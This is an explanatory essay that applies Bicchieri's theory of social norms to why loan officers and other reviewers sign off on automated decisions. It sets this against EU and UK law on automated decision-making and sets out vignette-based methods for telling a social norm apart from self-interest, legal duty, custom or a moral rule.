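# Empirical and normative expectations behind human sign-off on automated decisions

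## What is human sign-off, and what are empirical and normative expectations?

Human sign-off means that a person approves an automated decision before it takes effect, whether by requirement or by habit. For example, someone applies for a loan online, a statistical model estimates the risk of default, and the bank's software produces a refusal. The software could send the refusal at once, but the bank holds it in a queue until a loan officer approves, changes or rejects it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect on a person.

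In the loan case, the officer is the signer and the applicant is the decision subject. One reason the officer may keep signing is that the other loan officers do and she believes they think she should. Sign-off would then be a social norm as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). This matters in practice because officers who sign because of what they expect of one another can stop once they see colleagues stopping, while an officer who signs for her own reasons will continue regardless. No published study appears to have applied Bicchieri's full test to human sign-off, so most of the relevant evidence concerns other behaviour or covers only part of the test.

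### What counts as sign-off

"Human oversight" is a much broader term than "sign-off". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to mean the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The loan officer fits that description, and so does an engineer who monitors the bank's refusal rates and can halt the system but never opens an application. Only the officer signs off, because each refusal needs her approval before it reaches the applicant.

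Sign-off also differs from taking advice. Suppose the model only produced a risk score and the officer decided the application herself. EDPS calls this kind of software a decision-support system because it supplies recommendations and a person makes the final decision. Until the officer reviews the application, it has a score but no decision, whereas under sign-off a complete refusal is already waiting for her approval. In ICO's workplace example of the advisory arrangement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

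In practice, there is no sharp line between advice and sign-off. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to EDPS they frequently followed the tool's output. EDPS adopts the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under the influence of such recommendations. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation is very close to signing off, whatever the force calls the procedure.

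Monitoring without case-by-case approval is easier to distinguish from sign-off. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate entries for operators with "stop-the-line" authority, who can halt an entire system, and for auditors who examine a sample of the decision logs, for instance 10%. A bank that relied on such a sample would send out every refusal without prior approval and review one in ten afterwards. The ICO holds that ad hoc spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

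An appeal comes later still, and only happens if the decision subject starts it. The ICO describes a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the ICO treats the decision as lacking meaningful human involvement. For human involvement to be meaningful, an employee has to be involved before the bank applies the decision, while it can still be changed.

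The ICO demands more than sign-off. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and weigh the relevant data every time. An officer who approved two hundred refusals an hour without reading them would have signed off every one, but this would be only the "token gesture" that the ICO rules out. The guidance is not final. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

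### Four kinds of belief

The officer's reasons for signing involve different kinds of beliefs. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) classifies the beliefs behind any shared practice along two dimensions. A belief is social if it is about what other people do or think, and normative if it is about what someone should do. The paper's example is child marriage, but the same classification applies to sign-off at the bank.

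| | Non-social | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-normative** | Factual belief: "The model makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants." | Empirical expectation: "The other loan officers here approve each refusal before it goes out." |
| **Normative** | Personal normative belief: "A person ought to look at an application before the bank turns it down." | Normative expectation: "The other loan officers think I ought to approve each refusal before it goes out." |

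A normative expectation is a belief about what other people believe, so it can differ from the officer's own view. She may privately think that her review adds nothing, because the model errs less often than she does, and still be sure that her colleagues regard signing as a duty. She may also be wrong about them. If every officer shares her doubt and wrongly believes that the others regard signing as a duty, they will all keep signing, and each will think she is the only one with doubts. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri uses it to explain how norms survive even when most of the people who follow them dislike them.

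Empirical expectations can be false too. Bicchieri points out in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book, that people often cannot watch others follow a rule and have to infer compliance from its visible consequences. If those consequences have another cause, people will go on believing that others follow the rule even when fewer do. The bank's log shows the officer that her colleagues approved their refusals, but not whether they opened the files.

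Bicchieri reserves the term "normative expectation" for beliefs about obligation. Drivers ought to keep to the right side of the road because otherwise they may die, and she calls this "ought" prudential. The officer's thought "I ought to sign, or the auditors will catch me" is likewise prudential, while the belief that others think the officer owes it to the applicant to sign is a normative expectation.

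### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

Bicchieri's definition starts from a behavioural rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. At the bank, *R* is "approve each refusal before it goes out", *S* is the arrival of a refusal from the model, and *P* is the bank's loan officers. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

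1. **Contingency.** The person knows that *R* exists and that it applies in *S*.
2. **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow *R* in *S* on condition that she holds two expectations:
   - (a) *Empirical:* she believes that a sufficiently large part of *P* follows *R* in *S*.
   - (b) *Normative:* she believes that a sufficiently large part of *P* expects her to follow *R* in *S*. Some people need a stronger version, (b′), in which these others also want her to follow the rule and may reward or punish her.

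Bicchieri does not give a number for "sufficiently large". Each person has her own threshold and conforms if she believes that enough others do to meet it. One officer may keep signing as long as half the officers on her floor do, while another may waver when two colleagues stop. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest at least a majority, and leave the exact figure to empirical research.

(b) and (b′) reflect different motives for signing. An officer may sign because she fears a reprimand or wants her colleagues' good opinion, and both motives weaken when nobody can see what she does. She may also accept that her colleagues' expectation is reasonable, which gives her a reason to sign even when nobody is watching. Bicchieri therefore rejects the view that norms work only through sanctions.

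She also limits the term to informal rules. A statute or a page in the bank's manual that orders officers to approve refusals is a formal rule, backed by formal penalties. A social norm of signing may exist alongside the manual, and may be why officers take the manual seriously, but the written rule is not evidence that the norm exists.

The definition also requires the situation *S* to be a mixed-motive game, in which people's interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two loan officers share a branch. Careful signing protects the branch's reputation, which benefits both, but it takes up only the signer's time. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one officer, first when she cares only about time and reputation, and then when she follows a norm of signing.

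| She | Her colleague | Rank without the norm | Rank when she follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| signs | signs | second | best |
| signs | skips | worst | worst |
| skips | signs | best | third |
| skips | skips | third | second |

Without the norm, she does better by skipping, whatever her colleague does. Her colleague reasons the same way, so both skip and get their third-best outcome, although both would have got their second-best by signing. If both follow the norm, the game becomes one of coordination, in which each does best by matching the other. It has two stable outcomes (equilibria), one in which both sign and one in which both skip. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

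It is an open question whether real sign-off has this structure. An officer whose bonus depends on the errors she catches gains by signing even if she is the only one who does, so she has no conflict of interest for a norm to resolve.

### A norm that nobody follows

For Bicchieri, a norm can exist without being followed. It exists when enough people know the rule and have the conditional preference, and she calls these people conditional followers. The population follows the norm when enough of them also hold the required expectations and so prefer to comply, which makes them followers.

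A social norm can exist even when nobody follows it. During a month of heavy demand, the bank's officers might skip their reviews, each stopping because she sees the others skip. Signing would still be a social norm there, even though nobody signs, if each officer would start again once she believed that the rest had. Bicchieri's own example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They were avoiding situations in which a norm of reciprocity would bind them, which would make little sense unless they recognised that norm.

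A practice can also be common without being a social norm. Nearly everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter and expects others to, but this isn't a social norm, because each person would wear a coat regardless of what others did. The same may be true of a bank where every officer signs every refusal, so we can't tell whether sign-off is a norm from how common it is.

Some philosophers think a norm requires more than expectations. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account appears beside Bicchieri's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), hold that a norm exists in a group only if a significant proportion of members actually have the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant proportion know this. If every officer at a bank privately thinks signing is pointless but wrongly believes that the others value it, Bicchieri could still count signing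 as a social norm, while Brennan and colleagues could not. The disagreement matters for sign-off because an officer who doubts the value of her review has reason to keep quiet about it.

### Conditional preference as a counterfactual

The coat example depends on conditional preference, the part of the definition that cannot be observed. Saying that the officer has such a preference is a claim about what she would do if her expectations were different. On Bicchieri's account, an officer with this preference would no longer want to follow the rule if she came to believe either that others do not follow it or that they do not expect her to follow it. She might learn that her colleagues let refusals go out unread, or that they do sign but see it as a personal habit rather than an obligation. If she would keep following the rule in both cases, her preference is unconditional and she is not following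 a social norm. She may be following a moral rule, for example, or a custom.

The officer doesn't need to have thought about any of this. People follow many norms automatically, as default rules triggered by familiar situations, and Bicchieri treats the beliefs and preferences behind them as dispositions that become apparent when something disrupts them. Her example is a man who habitually tells the truth and has never considered what he would do in a world where people systematically lie. If asked, he may discover that he would lie too.

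The excuses people accept give a rough clue to which kind of rule they are following. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that "nobody pays" is a reasonable justification for not paying one's dues, but "all my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. If loan officers accept "nobody here checks those" from a colleague who signed off on a refusal without checking it, they are treating sign-off as a conditional rule. The clue is weak because people may accept an excuse out of politeness. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that even a careful survey of all four kinds of belief does not show what causal role those beliefs play. They say researchers need to change people's expectations, through experiments or vignettes, and see whether their choices change too.

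### The reference network

The expectations that matter are about particular people, who make up a person's reference network. In an example from Bicchieri and colleagues, a father deciding on his daughter's marriage cares about other families in his village, the elders, religious leaders and perhaps some relatives elsewhere, but not about what families do in distant cities. Researchers have to find out who belongs to the network.

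Some people in the network have more influence than others. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Bicchieri's later work mentions communities where mothers do not breastfeed from birth, and where a woman may give special weight to the disapproval she expects from her mother-in-law. The loan officer's network probably includes the colleagues who share her queue, her supervisor and the bank's compliance staff. It may also include officers at other banks if she hopes to work there. Applicants may want a person to look at their case, but that wish becomes part of her normative expectations only if their opinion matters to her. The executive who decides whether the bank will have signers has a different network, perhaps of competitors and regulators, so sign-off could be a social norm among executives but only a job requirement for the officers under them.

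### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Following work that Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1990, social psychologists draw a similar distinction between descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, and injunctive norms, which concern what people commonly approve or disapprove of. Someone who perceives a descriptive norm has roughly what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and someone who perceives an injunctive norm has roughly a normative expectation. The second match is looser, because people can approve of an act without thinking anyone is obliged to do it.

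Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" differently, to mean a pattern that people prefer to follow on the sole condition that others follow it, such as driving on the right. A psychologist who finds that loan officers perceive a descriptive norm of signing has measured what the officers believe their colleagues do. For signing to be a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense, the officers would have to sign because of that belief, and keep signing even if they thought nobody considered it a duty.

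## What other than a social norm could keep a person signing off?

A loan officer who signs off on every automated refusal may be protecting herself, obeying the law, following a routine, acting on a conviction, copying her colleagues or doing what she thinks they demand of her. The bank's log looks the same in all six cases. Bicchieri and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with child marriage, for which they list twelve existing explanations. They sort practices into five types: rational responses, customs, moral rules, descriptive norms and social norms. Sign-off needs a sixth type, legal duty, because data protection law and AI law both regulate human involvement in automated decisions.

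### Six explanations for the same signature

The officer may sign because she benefits from it. Perhaps she earns a bonus for the errors she catches, or wants a record that she looked at the file in case the applicant complains. Bicchieri and colleagues call this a rational response, meaning that each person does what best serves her own aims whatever others do. Those aims can include other people's welfare. An officer also responds rationally if she reads files because she wants applicants to get the right answer, and would stop if her reading never changed an answer.

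A legal duty usually falls on the bank, not the officer. The bank turns it into an instruction, which she obeys because she could lose her job if she didn't. If parliament repealed the law, she would still have that reason to sign off until the bank withdrew the instruction.

People follow a custom because their predecessors taught them to, and they may have forgotten the reason for it. A bank might have introduced approvals when its first scoring model was unreliable and kept them through three better models. In her later work, Bicchieri uses "custom" more broadly, for any behaviour that people share but adopt independently of one another, which would include signing off out of self-interest.

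An officer follows a moral rule if she signs because she herself thinks a person ought to look at an application before the bank turns it down. *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should*, a conference paper on why people avoid decision-making algorithms, argues that this reluctance can rest on values, although researchers usually attribute it to bias or irrationality. The paper is an ethical analysis of earlier literature, so it helps explain why a signer might have this motive but doesn't show how common it is among signers.

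Under a descriptive norm, the officer signs because the other officers do. For example, officers who share a queue might simply need a common way to tell which files are finished. Under a social norm, she must also believe that the others think it is her duty to sign.

The table gives the prediction for each explanation on its own. "Stop" in the column headings means that so many colleagues stop signing off that the number who still do falls below the officer's personal threshold.

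| Why she signs | She learns that her review never improves a decision | Parliament repeals the law and the bank withdraws its instruction | Her colleagues stop signing | Her colleagues keep signing but no longer think it a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Stops, unless her signature still protects her from blame | Continues, unless she feared blame only because of the law | Continues | Continues |
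| Legal duty | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Custom | Continues until someone questions the routine | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Moral rule | Continues if she thinks the bank owes applicants a person's attention; stops if she cares only about preventing errors | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Descriptive norm | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Social norm | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |

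Only the social norm depends on what colleagues approve of, so the last column is the most informative. It is also the hardest to observe, because officers can change their minds about a duty without changing what they do.

These predictions assume that only one thing changes at a time, which rarely happens at a bank. Suppose two experienced officers stop signing. A third may stop because she no longer expects others to sign. She may also conclude that the two found the reviews pointless, or that the bank does not discipline anyone for skipping them. In that case she would stop even if she had signed only out of self-interest or obedience. Her stopping is evidence of a norm only if her beliefs about usefulness and penalties did not change. Researchers can hold those beliefs constant far more easily in a vignette experiment than in a workplace.

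Bicchieri and colleagues point out that one person can have prudential and moral reasons as well as social expectations, and that the task is to find out which of them influence her behaviour and how much. An officer who has two reasons to sign, each sufficient on its own, will keep signing after she loses one of them, so a test that removes only her social expectations would not detect their influence. Motives can also differ within a population. The philosophers David Henderson and Peter Graham use the example of handwashing, which some people do for their own health and others, who have little to gain themselves, do partly because of what they expect of the people around them.

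### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

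A bank that qualifies for an exception can therefore either involve an officer in every refusal before it goes out, or send refusals automatically and provide a person for applicants who object. If the bank keeps signers when it could lawfully do without them, Article 22 cannot fully explain why.

The word "solely" leaves open how much the officer has to do. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that her involvement must be meaningful and that she needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank whose officers sign whatever the score implies may therefore still fall under Article 22.

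Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a reform under which it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

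The UK relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

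Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not specify what counts as meaningful, though ministers can make regulations on this and the ICO's draft guidance covers it. A British bank that provides the safeguards can generally let its software refuse loans without human sign-off. If the bank keeps its signers, the Act is probably not the reason, though rules specific to lending might be.

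Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that denies people loans. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

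None of this requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name. An organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

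For other high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organise the work themselves. A bank might comply without an approval queue by having a small team watch the model's refusals and step in when something looks wrong.

The rules on automation bias also offer little help to an overworked signer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems, and that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning from the software's maker will not give more time to an officer who stops reading because she has two hundred refusals to approve in an hour.

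Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

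Even the details of compliance are unsettled. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the high-risk standards, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The July regulation also relaxed a duty that affects signers' competence. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

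As of December 2026, Article 14 does not require any European bank to keep signers. Some banks may have set up sign-off in time for August 2026 and kept it after the postponement. That would be only weak evidence that they keep signers for some reason other than legal duty, because a bank that cared only about the law might keep them to be ready for 2027.

### How a law can change expectations

The repeal column in the table covers only a law's penalties and instructions, but a law can also change what people expect of one another. Once a law requires human involvement, an officer has reason to believe that most of her colleagues will sign (an empirical expectation). She may also take the law as a sign that people object to machines refusing loans on their own, and infer that her colleagues think she ought to sign (a normative expectation). If she has a conditional preference to sign when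 she holds these expectations, she has a reason to sign that does not depend on the penalty.

This makes it hard to learn much from a repeal. If officers keep signing afterwards, they may be following a norm that the law helped create, or they may have had another reason all along. If they stop, they may have cared only about the penalty, or they may have concluded from the repeal that others no longer consider signing a duty.

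Voting offers some evidence that laws work this way. Some Swiss cantons used to charge people a small, symbolic fine for not voting. In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell when cantons abolished the duty to vote. The loss of such a small fine can hardly explain the fall, so the law had probably also influenced people's sense of what they should do. The turnout figures cannot show whether voters changed their expectations of one another or only their personal normative beliefs, and the same doubt would arise over sign-off.

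Norms can also produce laws. Legislators may have required human involvement because they or their voters already thought it a duty. Comparing officers in countries with and without such a law would not isolate the law's effect, because the countries may have had different expectations before the law passed.

### Does a norm have to be conditional?

The table's predictions for a social norm come from Bicchieri's claim that people prefer to follow such norms only if they have certain expectations. Some philosophers and economists reject this claim.

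Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood require that group members actually hold the normative attitudes in question. They argue in *Explaining Norms* (2013) that norms function to make people accountable to one another. An officer holds a colleague to account for an unread file by judging that he ought to have read it and blaming him for failing to. She can do both even if she would keep reading files after everyone else had stopped, so on this view a norm does not need conditional preferences.

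Brennan and colleagues still use common practice to separate social norms from moral ones. Someone who accepts a social norm thinks an act is required at least partly because of what people in the group do. "We all sign here, so you must too" expresses a social norm, while "applicants deserve it, so you must" expresses a moral one. Bicchieri instead separates the two by whether the officer would still want to sign if her expectations changed.

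The two accounts disagree about the bank whose officers all privately doubt the value of signing. Only Bicchieri could say that this bank has a social norm. The accounts also disagree about a bank where every officer is convinced that applicants deserve a person's attention, knows that the others agree, and would keep signing even if the others stopped. Brennan and colleagues would call this a moral norm. Bicchieri would say that the officers share a moral rule, and that their expectations of one another, though correct, do not explain why they sign.

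Bicchieri defends her definition by pointing to pluralistic ignorance. A definition that required sincere attitudes would exclude norms that most people privately dislike but feel the same pressure to follow. A defender of Brennan and colleagues could answer that the doubting officers only think there is a norm, and that this mistake explains their behaviour well enough. On both views, the officers would probably stop signing off if they learned what their colleagues really thought. The disagreement matters more for how to study sign-off. A researcher using Brennan and colleagues' definition would ask officers what they think and what they know of one another's views, while a researcher using Bicchieri's would have to change the officers' expectations and see whether they still chose to sign.

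Other critics hold that people come to follow norms for their own sake. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2010 that some people want to divide money equally in experimental games even when they do not expect others to. The economist Herbert Gintis argued the same year that some norms can work only if people are disposed to follow them even when doing so is against their own interests. Sign-off seems to depend on a norm of this kind, because colleagues can see an officer's signature but usually not whether she read the file. If she reads carefully when nobody could find out, she may be following the rule for its own sake.

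Bicchieri can explain careful reading while still holding that people follow social norms conditionally. An officer who accepts her colleagues' expectation as reasonable has a reason to read files even when unobserved, but only while she believes that they have that expectation and meet it themselves. If she would keep reading carefully without those beliefs, Bicchieri would say that she follows a personal or moral rule. *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (Bicchieri, 2010) discusses the relation between social and personal norms in response to Nichols, Gintis and other commentators.

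Both sides can agree that some officers would keep signing off even if nobody else did, so part of this dispute is only about what to call them. The number of such officers is a factual question, and it affects whether sign-off survives. Suppose ten officers share a queue. Some sign regardless of what the others do, and the rest sign only if they believe that at least five of the ten do. If three sign regardless and the other seven believe a rumour that signing has collapsed, the seven will stop and the rumour will come true. If six sign regardless, the same rumour can stop only the other four, who will start again once they see in the log that six are still signing.

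The critics' view also suggests that people may respond slowly when their colleagues' behavior changes. An officer who has signed for ten years might keep signing for months after her colleagues stop, even if she started because of them. A researcher who watched her for only a week could easily mistake her behavior for following a moral rule.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Bicchieri and colleagues classify practices because each type calls for a different intervention. They want to end harmful practices, whereas a bank or regulator may want to preserve sign-off, but in both cases the right measure depends on why people follow the practice.

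If officers sign off out of self-interest, a better model can undermine sign-off, because officers find fewer errors and have less to gain from looking. The bank could restore the incentive by planting known errors in the queue and rewarding officers for catching them. It should first ask whether the reviews still do any good, because catching planted errors doesn't help applicants if there are no real ones left to find.

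A legal duty weakens when nobody enforces it, and if it is enforced badly, officers may satisfy it with a signature alone. Inspectors would have to check what officers do with each file and how much time they have for it. Custom is more fragile. Bicchieri and colleagues expect people to abandon a custom fairly easily once they realise the original reason for it no longer holds, especially if they have a good alternative. An executive looking for savings might end the approvals just by asking what they are for, so a bank that wants to keep them should have a current reason for doing so.

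Officers who sign because of a moral rule will keep signing even if colleagues skip their reviews, but the bank can lose the practice through staff turnover if the replacements do not share their conviction. Telling the replacements that 90% of officers sign would not give them that conviction. The figure could be enough to get them to sign under a descriptive norm, but officers may stop if they notice lapses and conclude that signing is no longer usual. Under a social norm, they would also need to believe that their colleagues consider signing a duty.

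Changing either kind of norm also requires coordination. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that the whole reference network has to take part, because people whose choices depend on others will not change until the others do. A manager who tried to revive sign-off by persuading one officer at a time would keep losing those she had already persuaded, because each would see that nobody else was signing.

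Correcting false expectations can strengthen or destroy a norm. If officers underestimate how many colleagues consider signing a duty, publishing the results of an anonymous staff survey could encourage them to sign. If most officers privately think signing is pointless and wrongly believe they are alone, the same results could end the practice within weeks. A bank that wants to keep sign-off should know which situation it is in before it publishes the results.

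## How does a vignette experiment tell a social norm from the alternatives?

A survey can show what loan officers believe about sign-off, and a vignette can test whether those beliefs affect what they do. Bicchieri and colleagues use a survey and then a vignette to diagnose child marriage.

### Five survey questions

Surveys for programmes against child marriage usually ask what people know, approve of and do, but rarely what they expect of one another. They therefore can't distinguish a father who thinks early marriage is right from one who only believes that his neighbours think so. Bicchieri and colleagues consider five questions the minimum.

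| Subject | What the researcher asks a father | What a strong answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How old were your daughters when they married? | Whether he follows the practice at all |
| Prudential reasons | What does a father gain or lose if a girl marries early? | A rational response, or a custom that serves his interests |
| Empirical expectation | Of 100 young married women here, how many married before 18? | A descriptive norm or a social norm |
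| Personal normative belief | Is it good that some girls marry before 18? | A moral rule |
| Normative expectation | Of 100 older men here, how many think it is good? | A social norm, if his empirical expectation is also strong |

The experiment identifies a social norm by ruling out other reasons for the behaviour. Suppose a father marries his daughter early even though he sees no advantage in early marriage and doesn't think it good. If he believes that 90 in 100 girls marry early, he is probably following a norm. If he also believes that most older men approve, it is probably a social norm; if not, it is probably a descriptive norm. This method fails for a father who would save on the dowry and also expects his neighbours' approval, because either reason might be enough for him.

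Fathers may also tell a children's charity what they think it wants to hear. To reduce this problem, the researcher can ask each respondent to toss a coin in secret, say "yes" if it shows tails, and tell the truth if it shows heads. Nobody can tell what any one "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate the group's opinion. Suppose 100 loan officers use the coin to answer whether a person ought to look at every refusal, and 30 say "no". Only about half would have tossed heads and been able to say "no", so around 60 of the 100 probably think a person doesn't have to look at every refusal.

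### Matched wording and rewards

To compare what people believe about others with the facts, a researcher must ask about both in matching terms. If 30% of fathers say early marriage is good, but the average father guesses that 80% do, the gap suggests pluralistic ignorance. If the researcher had instead asked fathers to guess how many men consider early marriage a father's duty, the difference in wording could explain the gap.

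Two questions can match and still not measure the intended belief. The 2014 survey's question about whether early marriage is "good" measures approval, whereas Bicchieri's definition of a social norm concerns what people think others should do. In the sanitation programme manual *Applying Social Norms Theory in CATS Programming*, Bicchieri and Noah (2017) come closer to this definition by asking respondents to guess how many others said people should use latrines because that is right. This wording also excludes people who favour latrines only because they are safer.

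Guessing what others think takes effort, and people who don't make that effort may assume that others agree with them. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore suggest a reward for a correct guess, such as a pound of dried figs. Bicchieri explains in her slides, *Measuring Social Norms*, that researchers want respondents to think about what they really expect and don't need the guess to be right. A reward also gives people a reason to be candid about an embarrassing local habit. The evidence on whether rewards improve accuracy is mixed.

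Researchers cannot reward honest answers about personal normative beliefs, because they have nothing to check them against. *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough) examined whether dishonesty in these answers distorts the paid guesses that follow. The effect was small and not statistically significant, according to *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms. The risk is greater if respondents know that others had a reason to misreport and adjust their own guesses to account for it. Loan officers might do this if they all knew that the compliance department would read the results.

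### Why beliefs alone do not prove a norm

Suppose every loan officer says that she signs, that her colleagues sign and that they think she should. These answers fit a social norm, but they also fit a moral rule that all the officers share. If the officers were following a moral rule, their expectations about each other would be correct but would not influence whether they sign. Bicchieri and Noah call such expectations "motivationally inert".

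A correlation between officers' expectations and their behaviour would not show that the expectations affect the behaviour. Officers who expect more of their colleagues to sign may sign more often because of that expectation, or they may sign for other reasons and assume that everyone else does the same. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to find out what the officers would do without the expectation.

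It is difficult to ask people directly what they would do if others behaved differently. A father asked what he would do if most of his neighbours gave up early marriage may reply that they never will. Bicchieri and colleagues think people find it easier to reason about an invented person in an invented village, and feel less pressure to give a respectable answer.

### The story of Mr. Badji

The vignette is about Mr. Badji, an invented father whose 15-year-old daughter is still at school. A respectable family wants her to marry their son. In one version of the story, most girls in the village marry before they are 16. In another, most finish school and marry at 18 or later. Two other versions describe the villagers' opinions instead of their conduct. In one, they say a good father arranges a marriage as soon as a good opportunity comes. In the other, they say he arranges an education first.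 Respondents say whether Mr. Badji will agree to the marriage, what might sway him and whether he should agree.

If researchers assign the versions at random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from the story they read. If their predictions then differ, that is evidence that the conduct or opinions in the story caused the difference. Researchers can also change who holds the opinion. If respondents expect Mr. Badji to follow his mother-in-law's view but ignore the religious leaders', the reference network of fathers like him probably includes her but not them.

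Researchers use the respondent's prediction about Mr. Badji to infer what the respondent would do. They rely on the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that someone they know little about would act as they would. The same tendency causes errors when a father guesses how many of his neighbours approve of early marriage.

Each Badji story describes either conduct or opinion and leaves the other unstated. A respondent who reads that most girls marry before 16 may infer that the villagers approve, so the conduct version may change both empirical and normative expectations. It therefore cannot separate a descriptive norm from a social norm.

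Bicchieri and Noah solve this by stating both expectations in every story. Their character, Shahid, lives in a village where nobody used a toilet in the past. He learns that either few or almost all of the villagers now use one, and that either few or almost all say people should. This makes four stories, in what researchers call a two-by-two design. Bicchieri also gives a version with percentages (90% or 10%), so that respondents don't have to decide how many people "few" means.

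### How to read the four averages

Each group's average answer is a cell mean, and whether the practice is diagnosed as a social norm depends on how the four means compare. The figures below are invented ratings, from 1 to 10, of how likely a character is to follow a practice.

| Most do it, most think one should | Most do it, few think one should | Few do it, most think one should | Few do it, few think one should | Diagnosis |
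|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No norm: self-interest, legal duty, custom or a moral rule |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Descriptive norm |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Social norm |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | Others' opinions are enough, whatever they do |
| 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | Each expectation has its own effect |

When the average response is the same in all four versions of the vignette, expectations don't appear to matter, but the experiment doesn't show what does. Bicchieri and Noah then return to the survey and diagnose a custom if people don't believe the practice is right in itself. At a bank, researchers would also have to rule out legal duty.

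The fourth row fits none of Bicchieri's types, because a social norm requires people to expect both conduct and approval. The last row is ambiguous. Bicchieri and Noah infer a social norm whenever preferences depend on both expectations, which would include this row. Under a strict reading of the definition, however, people follow a social norm only when they hold both expectations, so either one alone should have no effect.

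Averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose that of 100 loan officers, 30 always sign, 20 sign if they expect most colleagues to sign, and 50 sign only if they expect most colleagues both to sign and to think that officers should. All 100 sign when both expectations are high, 50 when only the empirical expectation is high, 30 when only the normative expectation is high, and 30 when both are low. These figures match none of the patterns in the table, although half the officers are following a social norm.

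The interaction measures how far the joint effect of the two expectations exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It equals the result with both expectations high plus the result with both low, minus the two mixed results. Here it is 100 + 30 − 50 − 30 = 50, the number of officers who need both expectations.

The calculation correctly counts the officers who need both expectations only if there are none for whom either one is enough. In general, when people either sign or don't and nobody reacts against the majority, the result is the number who need both minus the number for whom either one is enough. An interaction of zero could therefore mean that the two groups are the same size. Showing each respondent several versions would help to separate the groups, but would also make the experiment's purpose easier to guess.

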